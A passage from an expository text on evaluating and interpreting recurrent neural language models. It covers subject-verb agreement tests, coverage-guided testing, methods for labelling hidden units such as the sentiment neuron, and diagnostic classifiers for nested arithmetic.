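A nonsense sentence made by replacing words keeps the original word order, so a first-noun rule works equally well on both. Kuncoro and colleagues found that the subject is also the first noun in about 80% of the 2016 test set's sentences with several attractors. They built a control set that breaks this link, and concluded that the first noun had been helping their LSTM. The LSTM's error rates of 5.8%, 9.6% and 14.1% with two, three and four attractors therefore make it look better at finding the head noun than it was.

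Marvin and Linzen generated about 350,000 minimal pairs from templates. A minimal pair is two test cases that differ only in the feature under study, in this case a grammatical sentence and an ungrammatical one. They used an LSTM with the same settings and training text as one of Gulordava and colleagues' English models, and counted how often it gave the grammatical sentence the higher probability. Because the noun numbers are balanced, we can work out what each rule would score. The table compares those scores with the results, in percent, with the tested verb in italics:

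| Sentence type | First noun | Last noun | Head noun | LSTM | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The bankers knew the officer *smiles* | 50 | 100 | 100 | 99 | 93 |
| The farmer near the parents *smiles* | 100 | 50 | 100 | 57 | 85 |
| The farmer that the parents love *swims* | 100 | 50 | 100 | 50 | 85 |
| The farmer that the parents *love* swims | 50 | 100 | 100 | 84 | 78 |

The first row shows that this LSTM doesn't follow a pure first-noun rule. Of the three rules, the last-noun rule comes closest to the LSTM's scores. These results don't contradict Kuncoro and colleagues, since a network could use the first noun as one cue among several, particularly when the verb is far away.

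The score of 50% in the third row looks like guessing, but the separate results for each combination of numbers show that it isn't. The last column below converts accuracy into how often the LSTM preferred the singular verb:

| Phrase | Correct verb | Accuracy | Preferred singular |
|---|---|---|---|
| The author that the minister likes | laughs | 83% | 83% |
| The author that the ministers like | laughs | 51% | 51% |
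| The authors that the minister likes | laugh | 18% | 82% |
| The authors that the ministers like | laugh | 50% | 50% |

Changing "minister" to "ministers" lowers the LSTM's preference for the singular from about 83% to about 50%, while changing "author" to "authors" makes almost no difference. The LSTM's choice thus follows the nearer noun, with a bias towards the singular. But it could instead depend on the nearer verb, since "likes" or "like" always agrees with that noun. Putting this verb in the past tense would separate the two explanations, because "liked" is the same in the singular and plural.

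These results also show why the experimenter should fix the predictions and the scoring in advance. Marvin and Linzen suggest that the LSTM makes errors on the main verb because it gives singular verbs higher probability by default, and errors on the verb inside the clause because it may give plural verbs higher probability in sentences with several subjects. Either could be true, but an experimenter who can choose between them after seeing the results can explain almost any pattern. The scoring matters because the probability of a whole sentence includes the words after the verb. In Marvin and Linzen's word-by-word plots, the LSTM typically gave the grammatical verb the higher probability even in these sentences.

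Li, Wisniewski and Crabbé (2021), in *Are Transformers a Modern Version of ELIZA?*, used surface rules to measure how hard each test case is. They collected 68,497 French sentences in which a past participle agrees with an earlier object, as in "les offres que les directeurs ont acceptées" ("the offers that the directors have accepted"). Their four rules were to copy the number of the first noun, the last noun, the last word marked for number, or the majority of such words. The last-noun rule alone scored 88.6%, well above the LSTM's 80.8%. They then grouped the sentences by how many of the rules gave the right answer:

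| Rules that are right | Sentences | LSTM | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 32,311 | 96.4% | 99.0% |
| 3 | 13,222 | 84.0% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 8,869 | 66.5% | 89.5% |
| 1 | 10,946 | 55.7% | 84.2% |
| 0 | 3,149 | 34.9% | 74.1% |

When all four rules were wrong, the LSTM was wrong about two times in three. A bias towards the singular could explain part of this, since the LSTM was right on 96.4% of singular participles but only 51.6% of plural ones. That bias alone would give a group with many plurals a high error rate.

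The same bias partly explains a result that puzzled Li and colleagues. When they swapped singular and plural throughout the set, the LSTM's accuracy fell from 80.8% to 59.8%, a far larger drop than nonsense words had caused. The swap reduced the share of correct answers that were singular from 65% to 35%. Even if the LSTM's accuracy on singulars and its accuracy on plurals had each stayed the same, its overall accuracy would have fallen to 67%, so the change in balance explains about two-thirds of the drop.

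The later tests suggest that these LSTMs combine several surface cues with some sensitivity to sentence structure, but outputs alone don't show how. In *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*, Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019) examined the internal units of one LSTM and found that it relies largely on two of them to track grammatical number over long distances.

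### Where the test sentences come from

Natural sentences show how a network behaves on the kind of text it learned from, but the informative ones are rare. Only 561 of the 1.2 million test sentences from 2016 have four attractors. Finding such sentences usually takes a program that analyses grammar, and these programs make more mistakes on complex sentences. Natural text also makes cues hard to separate, as it did with the subject and the first noun.

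Templates let the experimenter choose whether each noun is singular or plural, but they reuse a small vocabulary. On Marvin and Linzen's simplest sentences, the LSTM's accuracy ranged from 60% with the verb "swims" to 100% with "is" and "are", so the average depends on which verbs are in the template.

Template sentences can also contain surface cues that their designer overlooked. Marvin and Linzen paired "No students have ever lived here" with the ungrammatical "Most students have ever lived here". A baseline that counts short word sequences chose correctly only 6% of the time, presumably because "most students" is the more common phrase. The LSTM scored 40%, and how much of that reflects grammar is unclear. *Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition* (2023) found weaknesses in two later collections of minimal pairs, BLiMP and Zorro, by running simple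 baselines on them.

A formal grammar can generate both the training data and the test cases, so the experimenter knows exactly which cues the network had. *Revisiting the poverty of the stimulus* (2018) trained RNNs on two small versions of English that differ only in their auxiliary verbs. One uses words such as "can", which never show agreement, and the other uses "do" and "does", whose agreement with the subject gives an extra clue to sentence structure. A grammar can also separate features that usually occur together. In *Can RNNs Learn Recursive Nested Subject-Verb Agreements?*, the grammar varies the length of a sentence independently of how deeply its clauses are nested. All six types of RNN in that study handled longer distances between subject and verb than those in the training data, but none systematically handled deeper nesting. However, a network trained on an artificial language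 may work differently from one trained on real text.

*Priorless Recurrent Networks Learn Curiously* (Mitchell and Bowers, 2020) found that RNNs also learn agreement in sentence structures that no natural language has and that people find hard to process. Learning agreement is therefore not a sign that a network learns as people do.

Nonsense sentences remove meaning while keeping real words and grammar, but they are unlike anything in the training text. In Gulordava and colleagues' nonsense sentences, neither form of the verb was ever the model's most probable next word, so the test compares two words that the model would not have predicted. Such sentences may also put the network into hidden states that it never enters on ordinary text, where its usual mechanism may not work. Success on nonsense is therefore stronger evidence than failure. Correct answers over many sentences show that the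 network can choose the right verb form without relying on meaning, but a wrong answer could mean either that it relies on meaning or that the sentence disrupted a mechanism that normally works. Checking whether the hidden state stays within its usual range would help to distinguish these two explanations.

### Generating inputs to cover internal conditions

Some methods deliberately search for unusual internal conditions. *testRNN* (Huang, Sun and colleagues, 2019) introduced a software tool of the same name that does this for LSTMs. The tool borrows the idea of coverage from software testing, where it means the share of a program's code that the tests run. *Tutorials on Testing Neural Networks* (Berthier, Sun and colleagues, 2021) describes three parts of such a method: a measure of coverage, a way to generate new inputs, and an oracle, which is a rule for deciding whether an output is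 acceptable.

Huang, Sun and colleagues (2019) define three measures in *Coverage Guided Testing for Recurrent Neural Networks*. Let $\xi_t^+$ be the sum of the positive numbers in the hidden state at step $t$, and $\xi_t^-$ the sum of the negative ones.

- **Boundary coverage** checks whether the average value of the forget gate comes close to the extremes it reached on the training data.
- **Step-wise coverage** checks whether the hidden state changes sharply at a given step, using $|\xi_t^+ - \xi_{t-1}^+| + |\xi_t^- - \xi_{t-1}^-|$ as the size of the change.
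- **Temporal coverage** follows $|\xi_t^+ + \xi_t^-|$ over time. In the experiments, it divides a stretch of steps into five segments and assigns each segment to one of three ranges. This gives $3^5 = 243$ possible patterns, and the measure is the share of them that occur.

The tool mutates inputs from the training data. It adds noise to images, and in text it replaces words with synonyms and inserts, swaps or deletes words at random. When random mutations no longer raise coverage much, it picks a condition that no input has met, keeps the mutants that come closest to meeting it, and mutates those again. The oracle counts an error if the network classifies a mutant differently from the original, on the assumption that a small change should not alter the correct answer. That assumption can fail for text, where deleting the word "not" can reverse the meaning of a review.

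On an LSTM that reads images of handwritten digits row by row, 200 original images gave 14% step-wise coverage. Coverage rose to 52% with 10,000 random mutants and to 100% with 10,000 targeted ones. The targeted mutants gave nearly twice the coverage of the random ones but exposed only 8% more errors, 244 compared with 226.

Coverage measures do respond to unusual inputs. Huang and colleagues trained one digit classifier with a backdoor, so that a small mark on an image makes it give the attacker's chosen answer. Adding ordinary test images to the training images did not raise coverage, but adding marked images did. The marked images made no difference in a classifier without the backdoor. Such measures could therefore help show when a nonsense sentence has put a network into an unusual state.

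However, even complete coverage doesn't explain a network. Network B counts 1s and gives the correct parity up to ten. A single string of ten 1s takes it through all eleven merged states and switches on every threshold unit, and every output is correct. An experimenter who measured only coverage and errors would find full coverage and no errors, although the network fails on the next 1. Testing every transition between states would reveal the failure, but only someone who already knew the states could check that every transition had been tested.

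Huang and colleagues use their measures to interpret the digit classifier, and report that it discards the blank rows at the top of the image, reacts strongly to the rows that contain the digit, and changes little near the end. This shows when the hidden state changes but not what it represents, and many different algorithms could produce the same pattern. Test cases are more useful for explanation when they target a specific claim. Some methods for extracting state machines do this by searching for inputs on which the network and a proposed machine disagree.

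### Two thousand cases without an error

Huang and colleagues distinguish two aims of testing, and a perfect score means something different under each. Debug testing is meant to find as many failures as possible, so its inputs need not be typical. Operational testing estimates how reliable a system is in normal use, so its inputs have to represent that use.

Suppose a network makes no errors on 2,000 test cases drawn independently and at random from some distribution. If its true error rate on that distribution is $p$, the chance of this result is $(1-p)^{2000}$. The largest error rate that still gives at least a 5% chance of a perfect score satisfies

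$$(1-p)^{2000} = 0.05, \qquad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/2000} \approx 0.0015.$$

At 95% confidence, the error rate could therefore be as high as about 0.15%, or 1,500 errors in a million sentences. For large samples this upper limit is close to $3/n$, where $n$ is the number of cases, so lowering it to 0.01% takes about 30,000 cases without an error.

This limit on the error rate applies only to the average over the whole distribution. In the 2016 Wikipedia test set, about one sentence in 2,160 has four attractors, so a random sample of 2,000 has a 40% chance of containing none. A network could get every such sentence wrong and still have an overall error rate of less than 0.05%, well within the limit. Dividing the 2,000 cases equally among the eight combinations of singular and plural for three nouns tests every combination, but with 250 cases each, the limit for each one is about 1.2%.

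The calculation also requires independent draws. Thousands of sentences from one template share the same few nouns and verbs, so they provide less evidence than the same number of independently drawn sentences would. The calculation doesn't apply to the 2,000 mutated digits in the first testRNN paper either, because the tool made them from a limited set of original images.

The limit also does not cover inputs outside the sampled distribution. Network B passes any number of tests on strings of up to ten symbols. Among strings of length 11, it gets only the string of eleven 1s wrong, and 2,000 random draws have a 38% chance of missing that string. Someone who had listed "counts correctly only up to ten" as a rival explanation could test for it with that one string.

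## Finding what single hidden units respond to

The agreement tests did not show how an LSTM combines its cues. To find out, an experimenter can run test cases and record the hidden state along with the outputs. The record is a table with one row for each step and one column for each hidden unit, plus columns for the cell state if the network is an LSTM. The experimenter then adds a column for each feature of the input that a unit might track. For example, a column for quoted text has a 1 for every character inside quotation marks and a 0 for every other character. The units whose values follow a feature's column most closely may track that feature.

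A common measure of how closely a unit follows a feature is Pearson's correlation:

$$r = \frac{\sum_t (h_t - \bar h)(f_t - \bar f)}{\sqrt{\sum_t (h_t - \bar h)^2 \, \sum_t (f_t - \bar f)^2}}$$

Here $h_t$ is the unit's value at step $t$, $f_t$ is the feature's value, and $\bar h$ and $\bar f$ are their averages. The correlation $r$ lies between −1 and 1. Flipping a unit's sign along with its weights leaves a tanh network's outputs unchanged, so the sign of $r$ matters little and it makes sense to rank units by $|r|$.

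Correlation detects only straight-line relationships. A unit that is on at a bracket depth of 2 and off at depths 1 and 3 has zero correlation with depth if the three depths are equally common, even though depth alone determines the unit's value. Mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another, would detect this relationship.

### Depth or position?

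Suppose a network reads strings of brackets and we want to find a unit that tracks depth, the number of brackets still open after each symbol. In "(((", the depth and the position in the string are both 1, 2, 3. The two features have a correlation of 1, so every unit gets the same score for both. Adding more strings of only opening brackets, however long, would not distinguish them.

In "()()()", the depth is 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0 while the position runs from 1 to 6. The deviations from the averages of 0.5 and 3.5 give

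$$r = \frac{-1.5}{\sqrt{1.5 \times 17.5}} \approx -0.29.$$

A unit proportional to depth now has a correlation of 1 with depth, and one proportional to position has −0.29. But this string introduces a new problem, because the depth is 1 exactly when the latest symbol is "(". A unit that only detects opening brackets would also get a perfect score for depth. The string "((()))" separates all three features:

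| String | Depth after each symbol | Correlation of depth with position | Correlation of depth with "latest symbol is (" |
|---|---|---|---|
| ((( | 1, 2, 3 | 1 | undefined |
|()() | 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0 | −0.29 | 1 |
| ((())) | 1, 2, 3, 2, 1, 0 | −0.46 | 0.52 |

We can also compare single steps. After both "(((" and "()(", the position is 3 and the latest symbol is "(", but the depth is 3 after the first string and 1 after the second. A unit that depends only on position or only on the latest symbol must have the same value in both cases.

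The feature column also has to line up with the record at each time step. For "()()()", the depth before each symbol is 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1 and the depth after it is 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, so an error of one step would change a correlation of 1 to −1.

### Finding units by looking at text

An experimenter who doesn't know which features to test can colour each character of a text by a unit's value and look for a pattern. Karpathy and colleagues did this with LSTMs trained to predict the next character of *War and Peace* or of the Linux source code. One cell started each line with a high value that fell slowly until the next newline. Others were active inside quotation marks, inside comments, or in the brackets after "if", and one grew stronger as the code became more deeply indented.

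The quotation cell stayed on through a passage of about 230 characters, although training passed error signals back through only 100 steps. Karpathy and colleagues suggest that such cells first develop on shorter passages and then also work on longer ones.

The LSTM's outputs are consistent with this. In *War and Peace*, newlines come about every 70 characters, and the LSTM predicted them much better than a baseline that sees only the last 20 characters. On Linux code, the LSTM was only slightly better than the baseline at predicting closing braces up to 20 characters from the matching opening brace. Its advantage grew up to a distance of about 60 characters, then slowly shrank. The network therefore carries information over these distances, but the outputs don't show that it uses the identified cells to do so.

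The labels also need more testing. The line-length cell might follow the number of characters since the last newline or the number of words, which rise together in ordinary prose. Testing the network on generated lines of very long or very short words would distinguish between these possibilities.

Colouring text works for one unit at a time. *LSTMVis*, a tool by Strobelt, Gehrmann and colleagues (2016), in *LSTMVis*, starts from a phrase instead. The user selects a phrase, such as "a little prince", and a threshold $\ell$. The tool collects the set $S_1$ of units that stay at or above $\ell$ throughout the phrase. The user can also require them to be below $\ell$ just before or just after it. For any other stretch of text, from step $a$ to step $b$, the tool forms the corresponding set

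$$S_2 = \{c : h_{t,c} \ge \ell \text{ for all } a \le t \le b\}$$

and ranks the stretches by how many units the two sets share. Ties go to stretches with fewer additional units. The user then looks at the top 50 matches to see what they have in common.

Strobelt and colleagues tried this on an LSTM trained on a standard collection of English text. Selecting "a very marked improvement" returned only other noun phrases, and selecting "has invited" returned verb phrases. They note that the tool can help users decide what to analyse next but can't confirm a hypothesis about what the units respond to. It can also miss a unit that signals a noun phrase with a strongly negative value, because it never counts that unit as "on".

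The matches usually depended on groups of units. In text, Strobelt and colleagues rarely found single units with a clear meaning, apart from those for quotation marks, brackets and commas. Single units with a clear meaning were easier to find in an LSTM trained on the chords of rock and pop songs, where some turned on at the start of a standard progression and off when it resolved.

### The average response to a word

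Ming, Cao and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding Hidden Memories of Recurrent Neural Networks*, describe a tool called RNNVis that labels every unit with words. It uses the change in a unit at each step, $\Delta h_t = h_t - h_{t-1}$, because the final hidden state is the sum of these changes if the network starts at zero. Each word's change then counts as its contribution to the result. The same word can cause different changes in different contexts, so the tool uses the expected response:

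$$s(x) = E(\Delta h_t \mid x_t = x) \approx \frac{1}{n_x}\sum_{t:\,x_t = x} \Delta h_t$$

where $n_x$ is the number of times the word $x$ occurs in the text. The label of a unit is the list of words to which it has the largest expected responses, positive or negative. For an LSTM, the tool uses changes in the cell state.

In an LSTM with 200 cells per layer, cells 48 and 123 both responded strongly to verbs such as "buy" and "sell", but with opposite signs. The words used to label units can also reveal a gap in what a network has learned. When Ming and colleagues examined a GRU trained to classify restaurant reviews, "bad" and "worst" were missing from the displayed words. The training set had about three positive reviews for every negative one. After they balanced it and retrained the network, both words appeared.

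However, an average can hide a unit's responses. The sign-flipping parity network has a single unit, which changes by −2 or +2 at every 1 and stays the same at every 0. In long random strings the two changes are about equally common, so the expected response is close to zero for both symbols, even though this unit stores the network's whole answer. RNNVis can also plot the distribution of responses to a word, which would show the −2 and +2 changes separately.

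Context affects how units respond to a word in trained networks too. In "I love the food, though the staff is not helpful", the word "though" changed the values of the GRU's units for negative words much more than it did when the two halves of the sentence were swapped.

### Scoring units against features written as code

A short program can compute features such as bracket depth, even though they depend on more than one word. In *I Like the Way You Think!*, Sellam, Lin and colleagues recorded the activations of a 128-unit LSTM as it processed Linux code, and compared each unit with dozens of automatically generated features. They found about a dozen specialised units, including one that responds to comments and one that responds to parentheses. Karpathy and colleagues had found similar units by eye.

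A second paper by Sellam, Lin and colleagues, *DeepBase* (2018), describes their fuller system. The user supplies a network, a set of texts, a measure such as correlation or mutual information, and a list of features as Python functions. Each function returns one number per symbol. For the database query "SELECT 1 FROM a", a function that detects the keyword SELECT returns six 1s followed by 0s. The system then scores every unit against every feature. A function can also return the current state of a state machine, so an experimenter can look for units that follow the steps of a proposed algorithm.

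Scoring so many pairs produces false matches. One of Sellam and colleagues' benchmarks has 512 units and 190 features, or 97,280 pairs. Even if no unit were related to any feature, a test with a 5% false-positive rate would produce nearly 4,900 matches. A standard significance test that treats neighbouring symbols in a text as independent would produce even more, because those symbols are related.

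An untrained network of the same design is a useful control. Sellam and colleagues scored the units of a trained English-to-German translation model, which read the English sentence with two LSTM layers of 500 units, and those of an untrained copy. High correlations appeared only in the trained model, where one unit tracked the length of the sentence. This makes it unlikely that the matches came from chance or the network's design alone. The labels could still be wrong, because a trained unit that closely follows one feature can also score well on another that usually occurs with it.

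### The strongest responses

A natural way to label a unit is to find the phrases in a large text that give it its highest values. These phrases can mislead because they also share properties that the unit doesn't respond to. For example, in "(((", a unit that tracks nesting depth and one that tracks position both reach their highest value at the last parenthesis. Ordinary text also leaves out phrases that people don't write, so if every top phrase is grammatical, the unit may respond to grammar, or the text may contain no ungrammatical phrases.

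Poerner, Roth and Schütze (2018), in *Interpretable Textual Neuron Representations for NLP*, generated phrases instead. Their method starts with a probability for every word in the vocabulary at each of five positions. It feeds the network a weighted average of the word vectors and repeatedly adjusts the probabilities in the direction that raises the chosen unit's value. The result might be a blend of many words, which no real input could match. To avoid this, they compute the weights at each position as

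$$p' = \text{softmax}\!\left[\frac{\log p + g}{\tau}\right]$$

where $p$ holds the probabilities, $g$ is random noise, and softmax turns the numbers into positive weights that add up to 1. Slowly lowering the temperature $\tau$ concentrates almost all the weight on a single word.

They tested this on a pair of GRUs trained on image captions. One predicts the next word, and the other predicts visual features of the image. The examples below come from output units, with misspellings from the model's own vocabulary:

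| Output unit | Best phrase found in captions | Value | Generated phrase | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next word "race" | finish line at a horse | 9.45 | horsed horseback motocycles enthusiast they | 13.32 |
| Next word "umbrella" | a woman sitting under an | 13.28 | campbell lawn raincoat under an | 17.54 |
| A visual feature | pizza a sandwich and appetizers | 48.44 | fangs calzone raspberries sandwhich pizzas | 64.46 |

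The captions suggest that the "race" unit responds to horse racing, but the generated phrase shows that it also responds to motorbikes. The generated phrase for "umbrella" still ends in "under an", which suggests that the language model uses small grammatical words, whereas phrases generated for the visual model rarely contain them. The "a" and "and" in the pizza caption were probably there only because people write captions that way.

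Poerner and colleagues maximised the average value of groups of hidden units in the GRUs, because a single unit quickly reaches the limit of tanh. On average, the generated phrases again produced higher values than the best phrases from the captions.

A higher value does not necessarily mean a better explanation. *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models* (2021), a survey, notes that generated phrases are often nonsensical and hard to interpret on their own. *Investigating the Encoding of Words in BERT's Neurons using Feature Textualization* (2023) argues that requiring real words can exclude the best input if it lies between them. The restriction helps when explaining behaviour, however, because a language model in use receives only real words. A generated phrase is most useful as a source of hypotheses, such as "this unit also responds to motorbikes", which the experimenter can test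 on ordinary sentences.

### Testing a label on new cases

Checking a unit's label on more text of the same kind guards against chance matches but not against confounds, because features that occur together in one half of a collection will usually occur together in the other half. The experimenter needs new cases that weren't used to choose the label and that distinguish it from alternative labels.

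In an LSTM tutorial republished by TOPBOTS, Edwin Chen trained a small LSTM to copy three letters, on strings such as "baaXbaa". To find out how it remembers the letters, Chen looked at the hidden units at the X. Unit 20 seemed to pick out strings that began with "b". But the letter after the X is always the first letter of the string, so for all 27 possible strings, a unit that detects "the string began with b" would look the same at the X as one that detects "the next letter is b". Later steps can distinguish the two. After "bacXb", for example, the string began with "b" but the next letter is "a". When Chen looked at every step, unit 20 was on whenever the next letter was "b".

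DeepBase has a general procedure for testing whether hidden units detect a given feature. It keeps the beginning of an input fixed and replaces one symbol in two ways, one that preserves the feature and one that changes it. If units detect conjunctions, then in "He watched Rick and Morty", replacing "and" with "or" should change their activations less than replacing it with "chicken". The system repeats this over many inputs and compares the two sets of changes.

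Sellam and colleagues tried the procedure on a language of nested brackets in which a digit can appear only at its own nesting level, so a 4 appears only inside four open brackets. They trained a 16-unit RNN with an extra signal that pushed some of its units to track whether the nesting level was 4. Replacing a 4 with another digit leaves the level unchanged, while replacing it with "(" raises the level. The two replacements changed these units in indistinguishable ways, which suggests that the units had learned to recognise the character 4 rather than the level.

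However, neither replacement gives a string in the language, so the units may have been reacting to unfamiliar input. The string "(((())))" would be a better test because it is in the language and reaches level 4 without containing a 4. Strobelt and colleagues had used the same language to test LSTMVis. They selected units that were on for both symbols of "(4" and found that these were also on at an empty pair of brackets. A unit that responded only to the digit would have been off at the bracket in "(4" and at the empty pair, so the label "nesting level 4" is better supported in their network.

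### The sentiment neuron

The best-known single unit in an RNN is the "sentiment neuron". In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) trained a variant of the LSTM with 4,096 units to predict the next byte of 82 million Amazon reviews. They then trained a simple classifier to label reviews as positive or negative from the network's final cell state, using a penalty on large weights that pushes most of them to zero. According to OpenAI's *Unsupervised sentiment neuron*, the researchers noticed that the classifier used surprisingly few units, which led them to one that predicted sentiment by itself.

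On the IMDB film reviews, a threshold on this unit classified 92.30% of the test set correctly, compared with 92.88% using all 4,096 units. Radford and colleagues took this to suggest that this unit holds almost all the model's information about sentiment. But the two accuracies would also be close if the other units held much of the same information.

Donnelly and Roegiest (2019), in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, checked this by training classifiers with and without the unit. They used IMDB and three collections of shorter reviews: SST and MR, which cover films, and CR, which covers products. The table shows accuracy in percent:

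| Units available to the classifier | SST | MR | CR | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All units | 91.76 | 87.52 | 91.38 | 92.28 |
| All except the sentiment neuron | 91.87 | 86.96 | 90.72 | 91.77 |
| Only the sentiment neuron | 88.52 | 84.52 | 88.33 | 91.46 |

Removing the unit lowered the classifier's score by at most 0.66 points, so the other units hold nearly all the information needed for classification. The single unit does best on IMDB, where it makes 11% more errors than all the units together, compared with 39% more on SST.

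Donnelly and Roegiest also trained 1,000 classifiers on SST, each using 100 randomly chosen units, and most of them beat the sentiment neuron. A hundred units have an obvious advantage over one, but some other single units did about as well as the sentiment neuron. The sentiment neuron is a very good indicator of sentiment, but the network also stores sentiment in other units.

These experiments removed the unit from the classifier's input but left the network intact, so they show where information about sentiment can be found, not whether the network uses the unit to predict text. Changing the unit's value inside the network tests that more directly. Radford and colleagues found that fixing it at a positive or negative value changed the tone of the reviews the network generated.

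It is also unclear whether the final cell state tracks the sentiment of the whole review or of its last words, since the two usually match. Donnelly and Roegiest separated them by adding "Wonderful" to the end of every SST test review. The accuracy of the classifier that used the final state of all the units fell from 91.76% to 52.17%, while a classifier that used the average cell state over the whole review stayed at about 89%. On the much longer IMDB reviews, one added word made little difference, but ten lowered accuracy to 50.30%. The final state therefore depends heavily on the latest words. The same test on the sentiment neuron alone would show whether "recent sentiment" is a better label for it. That label would fit Radford and colleagues' description of the neuron as an estimate of local sentiment.

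### Units that respond to several features

Many units have no single label because they respond to several unrelated features, which researchers call polysemanticity. One possible reason is superposition, where the network represents more features than it has units, so features have to share units. Superposition works best when few of the features are present at the same time. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out that units can be polysemantic without it. If a network stores two features $a$ and $b$ in two units as $a+b$ and $a-b$, both units respond to both features even though there are enough units for each feature to have its own.

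In a linear network, nothing favours representing a feature in a single unit over spreading it across several. An LSTM's gates, however, act on each cell separately, and Radford and colleagues suggest that this may encourage the network to keep features in separate units. This could help explain the sentiment neuron, but it is a guess, and the LSTMs that Strobelt and colleagues trained on text mostly spread their features over groups of units.

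Mixing can occur even in a network with two units. In network A, the parity network with two threshold units, each unit depends on both the parity and the latest symbol. Over long random strings, the correlations are:

| | Parity | Latest symbol |
|---|---|---|
| $h_1$ | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| $h_2$ | −0.58 | 0.58 |

The difference $h_1 - h_2$ equals the parity at every step. Someone who only ranked single units would have no reason to label either unit as parity rather than the latest symbol, and might conclude that the network tracks both features only roughly.

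## Decoding features from the whole hidden state

A search over weighted sums of all the hidden units can find features that no single unit tracks, such as parity in network A. A diagnostic classifier, or probe, is a simple model that does this kind of search by learning to predict a feature of the input from the hidden state.

For a numerical feature such as bracket depth, the simplest choice is a linear classifier:

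$$\hat f_t = w \cdot h_t + b$$

For a feature with several categories, the classifier computes one weighted sum per category and turns the sums into probabilities, $p_t = \text{softmax}(A h_t + b)$. The experimenter freezes the network, runs it on many sequences, and records the hidden state and the correct value of the feature at every step. The experimenter then fits the classifier's weights on some of the sequences and measures its accuracy on the others. Each sequence has to go entirely into one set or the other, because neighbouring steps have similar hidden states and a classifier could do well on new steps from its training sequences just by memorising the old ones.

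The choice of classifier limits what a result can show. Suppose a network stores only its last two input bits, in two units. A linear classifier that predicts whether the bits differ can be right on at most three of the four combinations. A classifier with a hidden layer can get all four right, but only because it compares the bits itself. If a linear classifier succeeds, the feature is available as a weighted sum, which the network's next update could also compute. If it fails, the network may still hold the feature in another form.

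Decoding accuracy also depends on whether all steps share one classifier. Hintze, Najam and Schossau (2025), in *Identifying Information-Transfer Nodes in a Recurrent Neural Network Reveals Dynamic Representations*, trained networks with 12 hidden units to remember three bits. In GRUs and LSTMs, each bit mostly stayed in the same units. In simple RNNs that always had to answer after the same delay, the bits moved from unit to unit, although this largely stopped when the delay varied during training. If two units hold two bits and swap them at every step, a separate classifier for each step can read both bits perfectly, but a shared one can't, because the unit holding each bit changes from step to step.

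### Two strategies for arithmetic

In *Visualisation and 'Diagnostic Classifiers' Reveal how Recurrent and Recursive Neural Networks Process Hierarchical Structure*, Hupkes, Veldhoen and Zuidema (2017) used diagnostic classifiers to find out how an RNN computes nested sums such as (5 − ((2 − 3) + 7)). The network reads one symbol at a time and gives the value at the end. The numbers run from −10 to 10, and every addition or subtraction has its own brackets.

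Hupkes and colleagues trained 20 simple RNNs and 20 GRUs, each with 15 hidden units, on expressions containing 1, 2, 4, 5 or 7 numbers. Most of the GRUs also did well on lengths not used in training, up to 9 numbers, with errors that grew slowly with length. They then analysed the best GRU. By eye, they noticed two units that changed sharply whenever the network should switch between adding and subtracting, but they could not tell from this how the network reached its answer.

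They therefore wrote down two strategies:

- **Recursive:** work out each bracket separately. At an opening bracket, set aside the value so far and the sign in front of the bracket, and start again from 0. At a closing bracket, combine the result with the value set aside.
- **Cumulative:** keep one running total for the whole expression, and add or subtract each number as soon as it arrives. A minus flips the current sign, an opening bracket saves the sign, and a closing bracket restores it.

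The table follows both strategies through the example:

| Symbol read | Recursive: current value | Recursive: values set aside | Cumulative: total | Cumulative: sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ( | 0 | 0 | 0 | + |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | + |
| − | 5 | 0 | 5 | − |
| ( | 0 | 0, 5 | 5 | − |
| ( | 0 | 0, 5, 0 | 5 | − |
| 2 | 2 | 0, 5, 0 | 3 | − |
| − | 2 | 0, 5, 0 | 3 | + |
| 3 | −1 | 0, 5, 0 | 6 | + |
| ) | −1 | 0, 5 | 6 | − |
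| + | −1 | 0, 5 | 6 | − |
| 7 | 6 | 0, 5 | −1 | − |
| ) | −1 | 0 | −1 | − |
| ) | −1 | none | −1 | + |

Both strategies give the same final value for every expression, −1 in this case, so correct answers can't show which strategy a network follows, but intermediate values can. After the 3, a network following the recursive strategy should hold −1, and one following the cumulative strategy should hold 6.

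This does not work on fully left-branching expressions, meaning those whose opening brackets all come at the start. The recursive value and the running total are the same after every symbol of such an expression, as in ((5 − 2) + 3).

Hupkes and colleagues trained linear classifiers to predict the recursive value, the running total and the cumulative sign from the GRU's hidden state at each step. On 5,000 expressions with 9 numbers, the correlation between predicted and actual values was 0.95 for the running total and 0.52 for the recursive value. The classifier for the sign was right 98% to 100% of the time on expressions with up to 5 numbers and 93% on those with 9. These results clearly favour the cumulative strategy. The correlation of 0.52 is weak evidence that the network does anything recursive, because the recursive value and the running total coincide at many steps, so a hidden state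 that held only the running total would still predict the recursive value fairly well.

The match with the cumulative strategy isn't perfect. The classifier's predictions drifted a little at every symbol, whereas the true total changes only at a number. The predictions were very accurate on left-branching expressions, but this doesn't favour either strategy, since both predict the same values there. They were inaccurate on right-branching expressions such as (5 − (2 − (3 − 7))), which should be the easiest case for the cumulative strategy because all the brackets close at the end and the network never needs a saved sign. The GRU's own answers were also much worse on these than on left-branching expressions. Hupkes and colleagues concluded that the GRU roughly approximates the cumulative strategy, and suggested a version that takes in each number more gradually. A third strategy that also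 keeps a running total could fit equally well.

### Gates that count

A classifier can show that the hidden state contains a running total, but not how the network updates it. In LSTMs that track nesting depth, the gates partly explain the updates. Shibata, Uchiumi and Mochihashi (2020), in *How LSTM Encodes Syntax*, examined LSTM language models trained on text from the *Wall Street Journal*. They found that the forget gate's values, $f$, were mostly close to 0 or 1, and that the amounts added to the cell state, $i \odot g$, were mostly close to −1, 0 or 1. When $f$ is close to 1, a cell value therefore usually rises or falls by about one or stays the same, as a counter does.

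Other LSTMs in the study read text with brackets around each phrase. In one, a single cell value had a correlation of 0.998 with nesting depth. It rose or fell by about 1 at each bracket and ended every sentence close to −2, which the network could use to detect that the sentence was over. Position in the sentence can't explain this pattern, because position only increases.

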